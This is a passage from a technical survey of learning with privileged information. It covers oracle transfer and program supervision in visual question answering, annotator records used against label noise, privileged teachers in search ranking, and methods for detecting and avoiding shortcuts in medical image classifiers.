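The model trained on detected objects lost 16 points when the answer distribution changed, although its input contained everything it needed. The questions in the changed test may be somewhat harder, but the model trained on annotations lost only six points on the same questions. This difference is better evidence than the oracle's own accuracy for the hypothesis that poor input during training teaches a model to rely on common answers. However, training on annotations lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 58.2% on the complete test with the familiar answer distribution, and made little difference on the complete test with the changed distribution (51.8% and 51.4%).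 On the latter test, it did improve an older and simpler network, UpDn, from 43.2% to 46.9%.

Even the 16-point drop does not show that the ordinary model reasons badly, because nothing in its input marks the questions on which the detector is right. An ideal reasoner that had learned that the detector is unreliable would also lean towards common answers on these questions, and would lose accuracy when those answers became rare. The model trained on annotations relies on every description, which raises its accuracy on these questions but lowers it on ordinary ones.

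The comparison also suggests why oracle transfer raised head and tail accuracy equally. In the last stage of training, the student's input descriptions are unreliable, which favors relearning the common answers. The student could then lose the oracle's reliance on its input while keeping other benefits of the oracle stage. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies used different splits of GQA.

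### Predicting the steps and their objects

Kervadec and colleagues tried to preserve more of what the oracle had learned by training the student to predict the program that GQA supplies with each question, as well as the answer. For example, if the question is whether a boat beside a flag is small or large, the program selects the flag, finds the boat beside it and chooses between the two sizes.

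A small recurrent network, the program decoder, starts from the same vector that the model uses to choose its answer and produces a sequence of operations. For each operation, it then scores every word of the question and every detected object as a possible argument, and predicts which operations use the results of others. The training loss adds the errors on all these predictions to the error on the answer:

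L = L_answer + αL_operations + βL_dependencies + γL_words + δL_objects

The programs are privileged information because they are available only during training. The model doesn't execute its predicted program to get the answer, so any benefit must come from how learning to predict programs changes its internal representations.

Without pretraining, adding program supervision to oracle transfer raised tail accuracy from 48.2% to 48.8% and head accuracy from 54.6% to 56.1%. The follow-up repeated plain oracle transfer over three runs, so its starting figures differ slightly from the first paper's. With pretraining, the combined method scored 48.0% on the tail and 56.6% on the head, compared with 47.5% and 55.2% for the ordinary pretrained model. Accuracy improved more on common answers than on rare ones, where the improvement is smaller than the reported spread between runs.

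Kervadec and colleagues added the parts of the program one after another to a model with no oracle stage, to find out which part mattered. The last two rows of the table come from a related experiment that included oracle transfer. All figures are percentages on validation questions, without pretraining.

| Training | Tail accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 46.9 | 62.2 |
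| Operations added | 46.5 | 62.5 |
| Dependencies added | 46.8 | 62.8 |
| Words added | 47.3 | 63.7 |
| Objects added (full program) | 49.9 | 66.2 |
| Oracle transfer, no program | 50.0 | 66.4 |
| Oracle transfer, full program | 50.4 | 67.4 |

Supervising the objects produced 2.6 of the 3.0 points gained on the tail. Kervadec and colleagues take this as further evidence that uncertain visual input is the main obstacle. The full program without any oracle did almost as well as oracle transfer without any program. If the two methods taught different things, using both should gain about six points on the tail, but it gained only 3.5. This suggests that the methods overlap a lot, although Kervadec and colleagues describe them as complementary. Both may mainly teach the model which objects go with which questions.

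Given one relevant and one irrelevant box, the student learned to score the relevant one higher about 97% of the time, but it answered fewer than half of the tail questions correctly. A model can evidently select the right box and still answer incorrectly, perhaps because the detector's description of the box is poor or because the answer depends on something else in the network.

### Why predicting a program might reduce the need for data

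The follow-up also offers a theoretical argument about sample complexity, which is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. The argument supposes that the correct answer y* has the form

y* = Σᵣ πᵣ(q) · gᵣ(v)

Here each gᵣ is one way of reasoning about the picture v, such as comparing sizes, and its weight πᵣ depends only on the question q. The second assumption is that questions calling for the same kind of reasoning have similar representations, so a simple linear classifier can recognise the kind. The third and most important assumption is that program supervision makes the network learn which way of reasoning to choose separately from learning each way of reasoning. The analysis also replaces the transformer with a large two-layer network and treats each gᵣ as a polynomial.

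Under these assumptions, the bound on the number of examples needed to learn everything jointly is higher than the bound for learning one part, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the length of the question's representation. Kervadec and colleagues put this factor at around 20 for lengths of 512 to 768. The model in their experiments used a length of 128, for which the same formula gives about 11.

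The paper concedes that comparing two bounds gives no definitive answer, since the true requirements may lie well below both. A bigger problem is that the argument assumes the separation that produces the saving. The argument also fits the ablation poorly. If the main difficulty were choosing the kind of reasoning, supervising the operations should have helped, but supervising them alone slightly lowered tail accuracy. The gain came from supervising the objects, which depend on the picture as well as the question. The theory makes no prediction about them.

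Program supervision added to the benefit of oracle transfer only when the decoder read the model's representations after words and objects had interacted. This is more consistent with the supervision helping the model link words to objects than with it helping the model classify the question, which requires only the words.

### Human attention maps and random ones

These gains alone don't show that the content of the privileged information caused them, and earlier work on visual question answering had already given reason for caution. Researchers had collected human attention maps by letting people sharpen the parts of a blurred picture they needed to answer a question. Two training methods, HINT and SCR, used such privileged cues to make models depend on the right regions, with reported gains of several points for both on the older VQA-CP benchmark.

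Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the cues used by HINT and SCR had to be correct. Both methods measure how sensitive an answer is to each image region by calculating how much the answer's probability changes with the region's features. HINT penalises the model if its ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from that in the human map. SCR, which took its cues from people's written explanations, penalises the model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does.

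Shrestha and colleagues trained UpDn with the correct cues and with three kinds of incorrect cues. The first kind reversed the importance scores, so that the model learned to depend on irrelevant regions. The second used random scores that stayed fixed throughout training, and the third used new random scores on every pass through the data. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs, in percent.

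| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the four kinds of cue were not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.3 in every comparison), and the variants tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. HINT with human maps agreed with its irrelevant and random versions (both right or both wrong) on about 90% to 92% of test questions, compared with 84% for ordinary UpDn.

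A meaningless cue could help on this benchmark because "no" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training set and a less common one in the test set. Anything that weakens a model's tendency to answer "no" will therefore raise the test score. HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2% with human maps, and to about 67% with irrelevant or random maps. With human maps, accuracy rose by less than two points on counting questions and almost not at all on the remaining questions. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On a related dataset whose answer distribution does not change between training and testing, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

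Shrestha and colleagues then obtained the same improvement without any cues, by adding a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. Test accuracy was 48.9% when they applied the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions.

Of the HINT variants, the one trained on human maps had the largest share of correct answers that depended on a relevant region, though only 30% did. The content of the maps changed which regions the model used, but this did not cause the higher accuracy.

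### Controls that privileged information has passed

Shrestha and colleagues' result covers two training methods, and privileged cues can work better with others. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trained models to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when given only unimportant regions, and to ignore changes in those unimportant regions. It also rewarded agreement between the model's sensitivities and the human scores. On computer-generated scenes with a changed answer distribution, UpDn scored 43.8% with correct cues, 33.3% with random cues and 36.8% with none. With real human attention maps, it scored 31.2%, 27.5% and 28.8%, respectively.

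Correct cues improved performance and random cues reduced it, as expected if the content of the cues matters. Hiding regions at random during training provided some of the benefit without cues, bringing the scores to 39.1% and 29.3%. The human maps added about two points over that stronger baseline. HINT and SCR did not improve significantly on the baselines in the same tests.

The older methods may also have suffered from bad data. Reich and Schultz found that the detector's output included every necessary object for only 30% of their GQA training questions. The usual matching by position also marked an average of 5.4 detected objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 had the right content. If the detector has labelled a cow as something else, training a model to depend on that object will teach it little about cows. After correcting the training inputs and the cues, Reich and Schultz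 measured larger gains from most methods on GQA, though LXMERT did worse with HINT. They found no consistent benefit on the dataset with human attention maps, but they caution that its sparse object annotations made a proper correction difficult.

Kervadec and colleagues, who cite Shrestha's result as a reason for caution, tested whether the content of the programs matters in program supervision. They replaced each training question's program with one from another question. Tail accuracy was 45.7% with these random programs, 46.9% with no programs and 49.9% with the correct ones, so the content did matter. However, the test had no oracle stage, so it does not show what caused the gains from oracle transfer.

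### A control for oracle transfer

A similar control for oracle transfer would keep the same steps and number of training passes, and scramble only the annotations in the first step. Reassigning the codes consistently across the dataset, so that every knife gets the code for "cow" and every cow the code for "sofa", would change nothing, because the network learns what each code means only during training. The layers that read the codes are also reinitialized at the second step.

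The scrambling would have to vary from picture to picture. An experimenter could pair each question with the objects from an unrelated photograph, so that the model could learn only the language of the questions and the frequencies of their answers from the oracle stage. If the student still rose from about 43% to 48% on the tail, correct annotations would not be needed to explain the gain. A milder version would shuffle the class codes among the boxes of a single picture, so that the model would receive the correct set of objects but not their correct locations. If the gain then disappeared, that would suggest it depended on the links between objects and locations.

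Another run should use detected objects in the first step as well, then reinitialise the visual layers and continue as usual. This would show how much the additional training and the restart contribute without privileged information. The run is as important as the scrambled ones because Provodin and colleagues found that longer training could close similar gaps.

Many correct tail answers do not depend on the relevant objects, so the comparison should also include a test that changes those objects. Reich and Schultz built one from GQA. They took questions whose answer is an object name, such as "cat", and edited the detected description so that the correct answer became "dog" or "bird", without changing the question. LXMERT answered 42.0% of the original questions correctly but only 13.8% of the edited ones. After training on inputs with corrected descriptions of the relevant objects, it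 answered 58.7% of the edited questions correctly, while its accuracy on the originals hardly changed.

This is a direct sign that accurate training input can make a model depend more on what is in the picture, and the original questions would not have revealed it. Part of the 45-point gain may have a simpler cause, because the edited descriptions are as clean as the corrected ones used in training. An experimenter could also make the opposite change and replace objects that are irrelevant to the question. *SwapMix* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this and found that 45.0% of a standard model's answers changed, against 16.4% for a model trained on annotated objects. Running both tests on students from the real and the scrambled oracle stages would show whether correct annotations had changed which objects the students use, even if their accuracy was the same.

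## Annotator records and activity logs: when the privileged model takes the shortcut

The annotated boxes in GQA describe the picture a question is about. Other privileged inputs describe how the label came about, such as which annotator chose it, how long they took, or whether a customer put a product in the basket before buying it. An oracle can use such a record as a shortcut and predict labels very accurately without learning the task, whether or not the deployed model relies on a shortcut. Researchers have deliberately used this effect to protect image classifiers from wrong labels. In search ranking, it makes some very accurate oracles poor teachers.

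### Blaming the annotator for a wrong label

Large datasets contain many wrong labels, and a neural network with enough capacity will memorise them. In *Transfer and Marginalize*, Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) proposed using annotation records to limit the damage. They imagine a lazy annotator who assigns labels at random. A classifier that receives only the pictures has to treat these labels as information about the pictures, whereas one that also receives the annotator's identity can attribute the randomness to the annotator.

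TRAM uses one network with two output branches. Shared layers turn the picture x into features. The privileged branch receives these features and the annotation record a, while the ordinary branch receives only the features. Both branches learn to predict the recorded label, but only the privileged branch's errors change the shared layers. After training, only the ordinary branch makes predictions.

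Suppose a picture of a cat is mislabelled "truck". With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error signal passed back from the output is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of each class and y is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. If the privileged branch can predict the label "truck" from the record alone, p − y is close to zero and the shared layers barely change. Without the record, training would adjust those layers until something in the picture produced "truck". The shortcut therefore keeps the shared layers from fitting the wrong label. But if the record also reveals the label of every correctly labelled cat, those examples provide almost no correction either, and the shared layers never learn to recognise cats.

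In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested both effects on relabelled versions of standard image datasets. CIFAR-10H has detailed records for each label a person assigned, while CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N have only averages over batches of images. In ImageNet-PI, the annotators are 16 trained neural networks, and the records give each network's size, general accuracy and confidence in its label. The noisy versions of CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N are deliberately bad, since they use a wrong label whenever any annotator gave one.

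Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then replaced the real records with artificial ones. The table shows the percentage accuracy of TRAM's ordinary branch on correctly labelled test pictures. The first column of scores is for an ordinary network trained without records.

| Dataset (share of correct training labels) | No record | Real record | Flag for wrong labels | The recorded label | The recorded label, only where wrong |
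|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (35.4%) | 55.0 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 38.3 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10N (59.8%) | 80.6 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 48.9 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100N (59.8%) | 60.4 | 59.7 | 62.4 | 34.9 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet-PI (16.2%) | 47.7 | 53.3 | 53.6 | 41.0 | 56.5 |

Real records raised accuracy by about 10 and 6 points on the two datasets that have a record for each label, but had no effect where the records were batch averages. The benefit also depended on how many labels were wrong. On a version of CIFAR-10H with 95.1% correct labels, TRAM scored 85.1%, slightly below the ordinary network's 85.8%.

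When the record was the label itself, the privileged branch on CIFAR-10H quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, including the mislabelled ones, while the ordinary branch ended up far worse than a network trained without records. Another method, which averages an oracle's predictions over many sampled records at test time, fell to 0.8% accuracy on ImageNet-PI. The privileged branch had hardly needed the pictures, so anyone who used it as the standard would wrongly conclude that the ordinary branch had missed something in them that a better model can find.

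The most helpful record also contained the label, but only for the mislabelled pictures. This gave the oracle a shortcut on exactly the examples from which there was nothing useful to learn. On CIFAR-10H, the flag that marked only whether a label was wrong did no better than the real record, and it did much worse (46.5% against 59.2%) when training continued to the end instead of stopping at the best validation score. The flag does not show which wrong label the annotator chose, so the network still has to memorise that from the picture. Neither artificial record is a practical option, because someone who knew which labels were wrong could remove them.

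These gains came through the shared layers, and distillation gained little from the same records. On CIFAR-10H, the student scored 45.4% when its teacher had real records, 47.9% when its teacher had no records, and 44.5% when its teacher received the labels. These scores are roughly what one would expect if a student learns the average of its teacher's answers, which still includes the wrong labels.

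### Random numbers as a record

The network can use a record to memorise wrong labels even if the record contains no information about the annotator. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a random vector, different for every picture, to the real records. Accuracy rose on all four datasets, including from 80.5% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10N. A unique random vector works as an identification number, so the privileged branch can learn that picture 4,017 has the label "truck". The improvement over the ordinary network on CIFAR-10N therefore did not come from the real records. Some of it may have come from extra tuning, because the researchers also tuned the size of the privileged branch and the weight of one of the losses for the version with random vectors.

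A later design provides a proper content control. Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Pi-DUAL*, split the prediction during training into two parts:

h(x, a) = [1 − γ(a)] · f(x) + γ(a) · ε(a)

Here f predicts the label from the picture, ε predicts it from the record, and the gate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each contributes. After training, only f remains. Wang and colleagues always add random identifiers to the real records, and they also trained a version with the identifiers alone, so the difference between the two versions measures what the real records contribute. The figures are percentages on clean test labels.

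| Dataset | Ordinary network | Identifiers only | Identifiers and real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 51.1 | 53.5 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10N | 80.6 | 83.7 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-100N | 60.4 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| ImageNet-PI, fewer wrong labels | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet-PI, more wrong labels | 47.2 | 47.0 | 62.1 |

Almost all of the gain on CIFAR-10H and the noisier ImageNet-PI depended on the content of the records, but on CIFAR-10N, random identifiers produced 3.1 of the 4.3 points gained.

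The large gains are consistent with the averaging result, which concerns a student that imitates predictions of the recorded labels, wrong ones included. These tests use the true labels. Pi-DUAL's training does not force f to reproduce a wrong label, because ε can account for it. The method works only if errors depend more on the circumstances of annotation than on the picture. If every annotator mistakes the same blurred cats for dogs, the mistake cannot be identified from the records.

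The trained picture model can also help find wrong labels. Wang and colleagues ranked the training examples by its confidence in the recorded label. On CIFAR-10H, a randomly chosen wrong label ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 95.4% of the time, compared with 81.0% for an ordinary network. When an oracle matches the recorded label and the picture model disagrees, the label may be wrong, so an audit that counts every such disagreement against the picture model could penalise it for correct predictions.

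### Clicks, baskets and purchases

An online shop ranks products before the customer sees them, but its logs also record what the customer does afterwards. A click is strong evidence of a purchase, and adding the product to the basket is even stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues used such features to train privileged teachers on Amazon's search logs. The students received only the query and the product's title.

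The metric was NDCG at 8, which gives credit for purchased products among the first eight results, with more credit for higher places. The scores below are scaled so that an ordinary model trained without a teacher scores 1.

| Teacher's privileged feature | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position on the results page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Click | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Added to basket | 2.292 | 1.073 |

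The basket teacher's lead over the ordinary model is seven times the position teacher's, yet their students are about equally good. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the best teacher did not produce the best student, but the difference between 1.082 and 1.073 is small, and they report no spread between runs for this dataset. The evidence that the student's gain did not grow with the teacher's lead is much stronger than the evidence for the exact order of the students. *VC-OPD* (2026) similarly reports that, for models that answer questions about pictures, how well a teacher did with its privileged input did not determine how well the student did.

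The basket oracle would be useless as a reference point. Its score is more than twice the ordinary model's because customers usually put a product in the basket before they buy it. The oracle can reach that score without learning anything about which products suit which queries, and no ranking model can obtain the basket data before it has produced the ranking.

The privileged features still helped the students. The first row of the table is the simplest kind of content control. It repeats the distillation with a teacher that has no privileged input, which gave a gain of 2.8%, compared with 7% to 8% with privileged features. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on three public ranking datasets, where they gave only the teacher the features most strongly correlated with the label. On Yahoo's data the ordinary model scored 0.517, the student of an ordinary teacher 0.522 and the student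 of a privileged teacher 0.566. On the other two datasets the ordinary teacher gave no gain, and the privileged teacher raised the scores from 0.402 to 0.417 and from 0.241 to 0.252. They chose the stage of training with the best test score, which makes all these figures somewhat optimistic, but they did so for every method.

It mattered that the teacher also saw the ordinary features. On the same two datasets, students whose teachers saw only the privileged features scored 0.380 and 0.205, worse than students trained without a teacher.

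### Why a more predictive feature can produce a worse student

Yang and colleagues constructed an artificial privileged feature so they could vary how much it revealed about the label. They started from human relevance grades between 0 and 4 and generated positive labels at random, with higher chances for higher grades. In their standard setting, a document with the top grade had only about a 4% chance of a positive label. They generated the feature from the same random numbers but with a lower threshold, so it was positive for every document with a positive label and for some others, much as clicks include nearly all purchases. As they raised the threshold, bringing the feature closer to the label until the two were identical, the student first improved and then got worse.

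Their explanation is that a very predictive feature lets the teacher reproduce chance variation in the labels. If two documents are equally relevant but only one happened to get a positive label, a teacher with that feature gives them very different scores. The student doesn't have the feature, so the difference is noise to it. In the extreme case, the teacher returns the labels themselves.

A second reason may lie in the searches without any positive label, which Yang and colleagues treated as unlabelled and which made up more than 97% of the Yahoo training data. In those searches, a moderately predictive feature is still positive for some documents, and these tend to be the more relevant ones. A feature identical to the label is zero for every document, so the teacher has little basis for ranking them. This could also explain why clicks produced slightly better students than baskets.

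For a mathematical account, Yang and colleagues turn to a linear model:

y = x·w + u·v + noise

The student sees only x and has to estimate w. The teacher also sees some of the hidden features u, and its privileged information z consists of the first d_z of them. The two kinds of feature are independent, so x reveals nothing about z. There are n labelled examples, and m further examples with x and z but no y. First, the teacher estimates the effects of x and z from the labelled examples. It then predicts y for all n + m examples, and the student fits those predictions using x alone. Apart from a small remainder, the expected squared error in the student's estimate of w is

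d_x (σ² + ‖v‖² − ‖v_z‖²) / (n − d_x − d_z − 1) + d_x ‖v_z‖² / (n + m − d_x − 1)

In this formula, d_x is the number of ordinary features, σ² is the noise variance, ‖v‖² is the variance due to all the hidden features, and ‖v_z‖² is the part due to those the teacher receives. A more informative z reduces the first numerator because the teacher accounts for variation that would otherwise act as noise. That variation moves to the second term, where the additional m examples average it out. But each new privileged feature also adds an effect that the teacher must estimate from the same n labels, which reduces the first denominator.

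Yang and colleagues describe a case with 10 ordinary features, 30 labelled and 200 unlabelled examples, noise variance 225, and 10 hidden features with effects of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following errors.

| Privileged features | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the student's estimate | 321 | 261 | 224 | 212 | 226 | 268 |

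The student does best with six features. The last four add little information but require the teacher to make four more estimates, and 30 labels are too few to support them.

The experiment with the artificial feature had a different problem. It made a single feature more predictive, so the teacher had no additional effects to estimate. In the formula, that change alone only lowers the error, provided there are unlabelled examples. The linear analysis therefore explains why adding privileged features can hurt, but not why a single feature that nearly reveals the label can hurt. Under its assumptions, no privileged feature can predict the noise term, whereas the artificial feature used the same random numbers as the label.

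Provodin and colleagues object that the theory shows no benefit without unlabelled data. This follows from linear regression, whose errors on its training data are uncorrelated with every feature it used. Because the teacher used x, its errors on the labelled examples are uncorrelated with x, so a student that fits its predictions gets the same estimate of w as one that fits the labels. The objection limits the theory but doesn't refute Yang and colleagues' experiments, because search logs contain huge numbers of unlabelled examples. The control student in those experiments also learned from the same unlabelled searches, and it gained less.

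### Gains that survive without the privileged content

Provodin and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers often credit privileged information with improvements that have other causes. They examined two standard methods, the distillation procedure of Lopez-Paz and colleagues and TRAM's weight sharing.

For TRAM, they returned to a small experiment that Collier and colleagues had used to motivate the method. Each training label was generated by

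y = (1 − a) · sin(2πx) + a · v + a little noise

where a is 1 for 30% of the examples, and v is a random number between −1 and 1. In other words, a lazy annotator supplied 30% of the labels. Collier and colleagues trained one network with a and one without on 2,500 examples, kept the features each had learned, and fitted a simple linear model to each set of features. The features learned with a gave an almost perfect fit to the expected curve, and the others a much worse one.

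The expected curve is 0.7 · sin(2πx), which depends only on x, so the network that was not given a had all the information it needed. When Provodin and colleagues replaced a with zeros, which cannot identify a lazy annotator, the advantage remained. They conclude that the gain came from the change in the network's design, which stays in place when a is zero.

In the distillation experiments, training the ordinary model for longer could close the gap, and soft labels may explain why. Each soft label gives a probability for every class, so the student may learn faster. If both models stop after the same number of passes through the data, the ordinary model may simply need more training. Faster learning can be useful, but it doesn't show that the student has learned anything the ordinary model couldn't.

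On the four real datasets where Provodin and colleagues found no gain for the students, the teachers outperformed the ordinary models, so the privileged features were informative. But the teachers' lead did not show how much of their knowledge a model without those features could learn, and it cannot have measured how badly the ordinary models had learned the task.

The best answer to the critique is an earlier study by Wang and colleagues. It compared real records with random identifiers in the same architecture, so neither the design nor the length of training can easily explain the difference of 15 to 18 points on CIFAR-10H and the noisier ImageNet-PI. Wang and colleagues also concede much of the criticism, noting that earlier methods, including TRAM, had not consistently beaten models without privileged information. Across these results, privileged content helped when it identified errors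 in individual labels and the method kept those errors out of the deployed model. It made little or no difference when the records were coarse or nearly all the labels were correct, so the results do not support a general verdict for or against the approach.

*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) later separated the two questions that the dispute had mixed. It calls the oracle's advantage over the ordinary model the potential of the privileged information, and the deployed model's gain after losing that information the realisation. If the deployed model's error lies between those of the oracle and the ordinary model, a large potential is necessary for a large gain but does not guarantee one.

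They propose estimating the potential before training, from the quantity

ΔZ = log Z* − log Z

Z is the average of exp(−λ · training error) over candidate models drawn at random before seeing the data, where the constant λ sets how heavily errors count. Z* is the same average for candidates that also receive the privileged information. In a small clustering task with eight data points per dataset, ΔZ correlated at 0.91 with the deployed model's gain. However, the oracle and the deployed model shared all their parameters in these tests, so the transfer could not go wrong. The basket teacher is an example of a transfer that did go wrong.

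Privileged information helped in a recent study of networks that learn from synthetic tables to make predictions about new ones. In *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, Ding and Akoglu (2026) generated the tables from random clusters of points and gave the network the clusters' means and variances as privileged information. The network trained faster and reached a lower loss. In the main comparison it kept this information at test time, which made it an oracle, but a version that learned to estimate the information from the table did about as well. Unlike a customer's basket, the clusters leave visible traces in the ordinary input.

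### Auditing the oracle first

An oracle can serve as a standard only if its extra input bears on the task and does more than reveal the label. Yang and colleagues' definition of privileged information does not guarantee this. It requires only that z reduce the uncertainty about y once x is known, and a copy of the label meets that requirement as fully as any input could, because it removes all the uncertainty.

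A useful check is to swap the oracle's ordinary input for another example's while keeping the privileged input the same. If accuracy hardly changes, the oracle isn't using the ordinary input, and its score does not show how much a model could learn from that input. The privileged branch that received the labels would fail this check. But an oracle can also fail when its privileged input does more than reveal the label. For example, an oracle given the outline of a horse can recognise the animal by its shape without using the rest of the photograph.

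Correcting some of the labels distinguishes these two cases. For the cat labeled "truck", an oracle that uses outlines should answer "cat", which is wrong under the recorded label but right under the corrected one. An oracle that has learned to predict the annotator will answer "truck", so correcting the label turns its success into an error. The new labels must come from people who did not produce the privileged input, which for GQA would mean annotators who had not seen the scene graphs.

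The oracle also needs a test on new examples with new records. Random identifiers can produce perfect accuracy in training, but they don't help with a picture the network has never seen. A large drop in accuracy from the training set to the new examples would show that the oracle had used its records to look up training examples.

Purchases need a different check because they are events, not somebody's judgements. The main check is when the privileged feature came into existence. Clicks and baskets come after the ranking, so an oracle that uses them has information that no ranking model could have had. Yang and colleagues also mention features that exist before the ranking but take too much computation to use while a customer waits. An oracle built from those would be a fairer standard, since its advantage over the ranking model would show what the shop could gain by doing the computation.

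## Image classifiers: teachers and references built without the shortcut

X-rays of a collapsed lung often show a chest drain, because hospitals take many of them after treatment has begun. A classifier can learn to recognise the drain, and will then tend to miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. An oracle trained on the same X-rays might rely on the drain too. One way to get a more trustworthy reference is to train it on X-rays in which the drain cannot help, for instance because no patient has one.

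Such a reference takes ordinary X-rays as input, so it is not an oracle. Its privilege comes from its training data, because someone knew which images were free of the shortcut. A hospital could deploy the reference if it had enough clean images to train it well. Hospitals usually have only a few, so researchers have used clean-trained models mainly to detect shortcuts in other models and to serve as teachers for them.

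### The layer at which a prediction settles

The early layers of an image classifier respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, and later layers combine these into shapes. A coloured mark is simpler than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, so a network that relies on the mark should need fewer layers to reach its answer. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, used this idea to build a test based on prediction depth. To find a picture's prediction depth, researchers usually compare its representation at every layer with those of the training pictures and take the most common class among the nearest ones. The prediction depth is the first layer where this class matches the network's final answer and continues to match it through the last layer.

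*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) describes how Boland's group ran the test. The group trained one classifier on images without a shortcut and another on images with an added one, such as a small red square or a semi-opaque curved line, that always accompanied one class. It then ran both classifiers on the same test set, where the shortcut was equally common in both classes, and compared their average prediction depths with a t-test. The group also used KL divergence to identify the layers at which the shortcut appeared. The depth of these layers correlated with the shortcut's visual complexity and with how much the network relied on it.

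A low prediction depth is not enough to show shortcut reliance, since some diseases are easy to recognise. The clean-trained classifier provides a reference for the depth needed to recognise the disease without a shortcut. As Dombrowski and colleagues point out, the method therefore needs shortcut-free data, and it had been tested only on artificial shortcuts. Anyone who can build a test set with a balanced shortcut can detect reliance on it more simply by measuring accuracy, although prediction depth also indicates where in the network the reliance occurs.

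A later study found that the location depends on the kind of shortcut. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, attached a small linear classifier, or probe, to each intermediate layer of networks trained to detect collapsed lungs. They measured the confidence of each probe over a set of pictures as

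C = Σₓ |f(x) − 0.5|

where f(x) is the probability of disease that the probe assigns to picture x. Faint noise across the whole picture made even the earliest layers far more confident than those of a clean-trained network. Small squares had a large effect only in later layers. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, placed 17 probes in the image encoder of a medical vision-language model and studied shortcuts that occur naturally in hospital data. Their confidence curves also suggest that different shortcuts emerge at different depths.

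The rest of a network may not use the information that a probe, a simple classifier, can extract from one layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, instead measured the effect on errors. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on clean pictures and the others, in parallel, on pictures with a shortcut. On one task, telling waterbirds from landbirds, a ResNet-18 network misclassified 2.1% of the test pictures after clean training and 18.2% after training on pictures whose background nearly always matched the bird.

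No single block accounted for these increases in error. When every block except the last learned from clean pictures, at least 83% of the additional error disappeared in all three tasks and all four architectures. When only the last block, a single linear layer, learned from clean pictures, 67% to 88% of it disappeared. The other blocks had therefore kept most of the useful features despite the shortcut, and the last layer had largely stopped using them. The layer where a shortcut first becomes visible may not be the best place to remove it. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that layer-specific interventions must suit the dataset and the architecture.

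### A teacher that receives only the relevant evidence

A teacher can also avoid a shortcut because its input leaves the shortcut out. *Teaching Invariance Using Privileged Mediation Information* (Zapzalka and Makar, 2024) uses the diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis as an example. In its causal diagram, the disease (Y) affects the state of the joint (M), which in turn affects the X-ray (X). M is called a mediator because the disease affects the X-ray only through M. The X-ray also depends on V, which stands for irrelevant influences such as the quality of the equipment. V neither causes the disease nor results from it, but the two are correlated in the training data, perhaps because patients with advanced disease more often go to places with poorer equipment.

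The privileged teacher receives M alone, for example as an expert's measurements of the joint, and learns

g(M) = E[Y | M]

which is the probability of disease given the state of the joint. The student then learns to predict g(M) from the X-ray.

With unlimited data, an exact teacher would add nothing to the labels. This teacher is deliberately inexact because it has no access to the quality of the X-ray, which would improve predictions in the training data even when M is known. Withholding the ordinary input from the teacher made the students worse in Yang and colleagues' search experiments, but that input contained relevant evidence. In this diagram, the X-ray adds nothing to M except potential shortcuts.

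The argument assumes that M carries the disease's entire effect on the X-ray, that only the relation between V and Y changes from one hospital to another, and that the X-ray determines M exactly, so that M = π(X) for some function π. The best student is then g(π(X)), whose predictions do not depend on V. But if an X-ray is too blurred to show the joint clearly, V can influence the prediction again, as the grass did in the blurred photograph of a brown animal. This is a problem for the paper's example, where the shortcut is poor image quality, which may also hide the joint.

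Zapzalka and Makar tested the method on three datasets:

| Input | Shortcut | What the teacher received |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of birds | Land or water background | The bird cut out from its background |
| Knee X-rays | Boxes imitating metal markers | Width of the joint space |
| Food reviews | Altered spellings of "a" and "the" | A summary of the review |

In the hardest version, the shortcut agreed with the label in every training example. A common remedy, which minimises the error on the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut, did no better than ordinary training in this version because some combinations never occurred. On the bird and knee images, the student performed about as well as an ordinary model when the shortcut still predicted the label, and better whenever the correlation changed. The reviews violated the first assumption, because a summary leaves out some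 of the information in a review that helps predict its score. The student still did better than an ordinary model on most of the changed distributions, but worse on those close to the training data.

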